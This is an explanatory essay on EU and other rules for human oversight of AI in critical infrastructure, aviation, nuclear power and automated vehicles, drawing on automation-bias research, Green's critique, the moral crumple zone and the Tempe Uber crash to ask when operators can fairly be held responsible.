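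The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify AI used in infrastructure as high-risk only if it directly protects that infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous condition, triggering a safe stop or supervising another safety system. They exclude AI that is "merely supportive" or informational. The government must also have designated the organisation using the system as critical, so the same program could be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one.

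The European Commission's draft examples in *Critical Infrastructure* show how hard it is to draw the line between high-risk systems and others. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it does so to support decisions about stability or shutdown, but not if it flags them for a human operator to check. A system that warns the control centre of an impending outage is also not high-risk, because it only adds to the operator's options and a false warning would not itself cause an outage.

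That reasoning overlooks cases where the system fails to give a warning. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, mammogram readers missed more cancers when an AI left those cancers unmarked than when they read without AI. Grid operators who rely on a warning system may likewise look less carefully when it gives no warning. The draft guidelines take a sounder position elsewhere. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the guidelines, a system can still be high-risk when a human is involved. Excluding advisory tools is hard to reconcile with that principle and with point (b) of Article 14, which is aimed mainly at systems that advise people.

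The Act requires little for the operator's benefit when a system is not high-risk. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough. Since the Omnibus, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

### Later dates and missing standards

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates:

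| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists the same dates. The delay came partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The first such standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

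The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published the English version as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It has separate clauses on the time available to react, cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, overload, and testing for automation bias. Article 14 mentions only awareness of that bias. According to DIN, the public could comment until 7 October 2026, so the text may still change. If the final version makes such tests a normal part of compliance, the EU's oversight rule will come much closer to requiring demonstrated performance.

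Many systems may never have to comply with Article 14. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Omnibus clarified who benefits from this exemption. Industrial control systems can stay in use for decades, so a grid company that installs a program in early 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could still be running it in the 2040s without having to comply.

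### People beside machines

The Omnibus took robots and other machinery out of the direct scope of the AI Act's technical requirements and required the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

The Regulation already requires machines that learn or act with some autonomy to communicate, where relevant, what they are going to do and why, in a way their operators can understand. These machines must not act outside their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Manufacturers also have to consider the psychological stress of working near them. An autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless forklift, needs a function that lets a supervisor remotely stop it or send it to a safe position.

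These rules concern ability and place most of the burden on the machine, following an older principle in machine safety. A standard described in *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* requires designers first to remove a hazard, then to add guards or other protection, and to rely on instructions to the user only as a last step. A manufacturer who puts a warning label on a robot that could have had a guard has not followed this order. Article 14 sets no such order, since the provider may build a safeguard into the system or leave it to the deployer.

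### Aviation and nuclear power

The AI Act applies to aviation indirectly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA made its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and the comment period ended in February 2026. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the agency was still working towards binding rules.

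EASA's draft mainly covers what the end user should be able to do, such as understand and direct the AI. Existing aviation rules also test performance. Airline pilots in Europe have to pass a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator. Manufacturers of large aircraft must show that a crew can use the cockpit equipment safely and manage the errors they are likely to make, often by watching pilots use it. EASA still has to settle whether tests of crews working with an AI co-pilot will include cases where the AI gives wrong advice.

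In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out non-binding principles. The regulators want scrutiny to depend on how much harm a failure of the AI could cause and how much autonomy the AI has. They also expect developers to apply existing safety engineering and to consider how the AI will affect the people and organisations that work with it.

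The principles require only ability from the operator, but they rest on much stricter licensing, which is based on the demonstrated performance of both people and designs. Reactor operators in the United States must pass a written examination and an operating test to get a licence, and then another operating test every year. When a company designs a new control room, the American regulator's review guidance calls for trials in which crews handle realistic events in a simulator.

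A crew could still pass such a trial with an AI whose advice happened to be right throughout, as it was for the participants in the CISC experiment. Regulators could close this gap without a new law by adding scenarios in which the AI misdiagnoses the fault. Nuclear power and aviation are among the industries best placed to do this because they already test their staff in simulators. Water companies have no comparable tradition of testing control-room staff this way, and the AI Act does not require them to start.

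### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from various countries. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that a person be free to reject the algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. He argued that all three approaches depend on abilities that people mostly lack. In experiments, people have deferred to bad advice, overridden good advice, and failed to tell the two apart.

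If people cannot oversee an algorithm effectively, requiring them to do so makes matters worse. An agency can buy an unreliable algorithm, point to the official who signs off each decision, and present the risk as under control. Vendors and managers then have less reason to fix the algorithm, and when it causes harm they can blame the official. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people regard human oversight as "a panacea".

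Green proposes overseeing the institution instead of relying on the individual. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. If experiments showed that officials could not spot the algorithm's mistakes, the agency would have to improve it, find another form of oversight or give up the plan.

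One objection to Green is that his account of human ability is too general. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people working with AI outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone when the person alone was better than the AI. A licensed reactor operator, who can check a diagnosis against a second gauge, is also in a stronger position than a clerk who has no way to test a risk score. Green wrote about government decisions on matters such as benefits and bail, where officials may never learn whether they decided correctly.

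Others accept the evidence but think designers and lawmakers can improve oversight. Sterz and colleagues argued in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can work if the person has enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepted in 2023 that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposed building distrust of them into the rules, for example by having more than one person decide and limiting how long anyone holds the role.

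These replies weaken Green's conclusion less than they seem to, because he argues that anyone who relies on human oversight should have to prove it works, not that people can never oversee machines. A company that meets Sterz and colleagues' conditions should be able to produce that evidence. His demand also fits safety engineering, where engineers test a relief valve before counting it as protection.

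In most safety-critical work, the remedy would need a specialist regulator in place of the public, because a vote is a poor way to decide whether a chemical plant's automatic shutdown has the right limits. Advance review also covers only the failures somebody has thought of, so there is still reason to keep a capable person at the controls, even when nobody can prove in advance what they will add.

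### The moral crumple zone

Green's worry about shifting blame builds on the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish used the term for cases in which people attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over what an automated system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human in an automated system can similarly end up absorbing the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

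Elish's main cases were Three Mile Island and Air France 447. In both, operators made real mistakes, which early accounts emphasised. But the operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading instrument, and the crew of flight 447 had a stall warning that stopped when it should have sounded. Elish argued that control had passed to machines and the organisations that designed them, while the public and the courts still looked for the nearest person to blame. She did not claim that such operators are innocent.

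### After the Tempe crash

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 is the best-known test of this idea. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests in the state. The county attorney had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so a prosecutor from another county reviewed the evidence. In March 2019, she found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

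A grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020, but no manager or engineer faced charges. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's definition fits this case only in part. The driver had more than limited control, since she could brake at any moment, but she was looking at her phone. The accident investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so holding her responsible was not in itself a mistake.

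The idea better fits how the company was treated. Uber's decisions about braking, staffing and supervision each made a lapse more likely or more deadly, but none led to a conviction. Criminal law tends to produce this result because prosecutors need to connect a particular act to a death, which is easier with a driver's phone use than with a series of decisions by many people.

Courts can also hold an operator's managers responsible. After the Überlingen collision, a bereaved father killed the controller who had been on duty. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air navigation company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide over the conditions that left one controller working alone that night.

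Under a new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, manufacturers must compensate people harmed by defective software, including AI, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. A mistake by a third party, such as a safety driver, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, but operators can still face prosecution.

### What would make an operator's responsibility fair?

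It is fair to hold operators responsible for what they could realistically have done. That depends on whether they had enough time, information, authority and training:

| Condition | At the tank | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The warning comes early enough to check the diagnosis and act | Probably enough for a driver watching the road, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Information | A second gauge, and a sign when the program is unsure | A view of the road, but no sign that the software was confused |
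| Authority | The operator may stop the pump without asking a manager | Full control of the brakes and steering |
| Training | Practice with wrong advice and failed sensors | Training and a ban on phones, but little supervision |

When one of these is missing, responsibility should move to whoever could have provided it. If the tank fails at minute 15 and the backup takes three minutes to work, a first warning from the program at minute 13 comes too late. The engineers who set the warning time are then at fault, not the operator. If the warning came at minute 5 and the operator was watching a film, the operator shares the blame with any manager who knew that people watched films on the night shift.

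Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. If the car asks them to take over, they get a set period to do so before responsibility returns to them. The government plans to bring the main provisions into force in 2027. A driver in the same position as the one in Tempe would not be protected, because a test car that needs constant supervision doesn't count as driving itself.

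European aviation has a related principle called just culture. Staff should not be punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not excused. The principle encourages people to report mistakes before they cause accidents, though it leaves national criminal law in place.

Operators who are blamed for a failure also need evidence. The program's logs may be the only proof that it displayed the wrong diagnosis, and the company that keeps them may be trying to shift the blame onto the operator. Storing the logs for six months helps only if the operator or an independent investigator can see them.

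An employer can undo all of this by how it handles ordinary disagreements with the program. If managers question every operator who overrides a correct diagnosis but never one who follows a wrong diagnosis, the safest way for operators to protect their careers is to accept the program's advice. They then stop using the override button, even though it still works and the plant still complies with Article 14.
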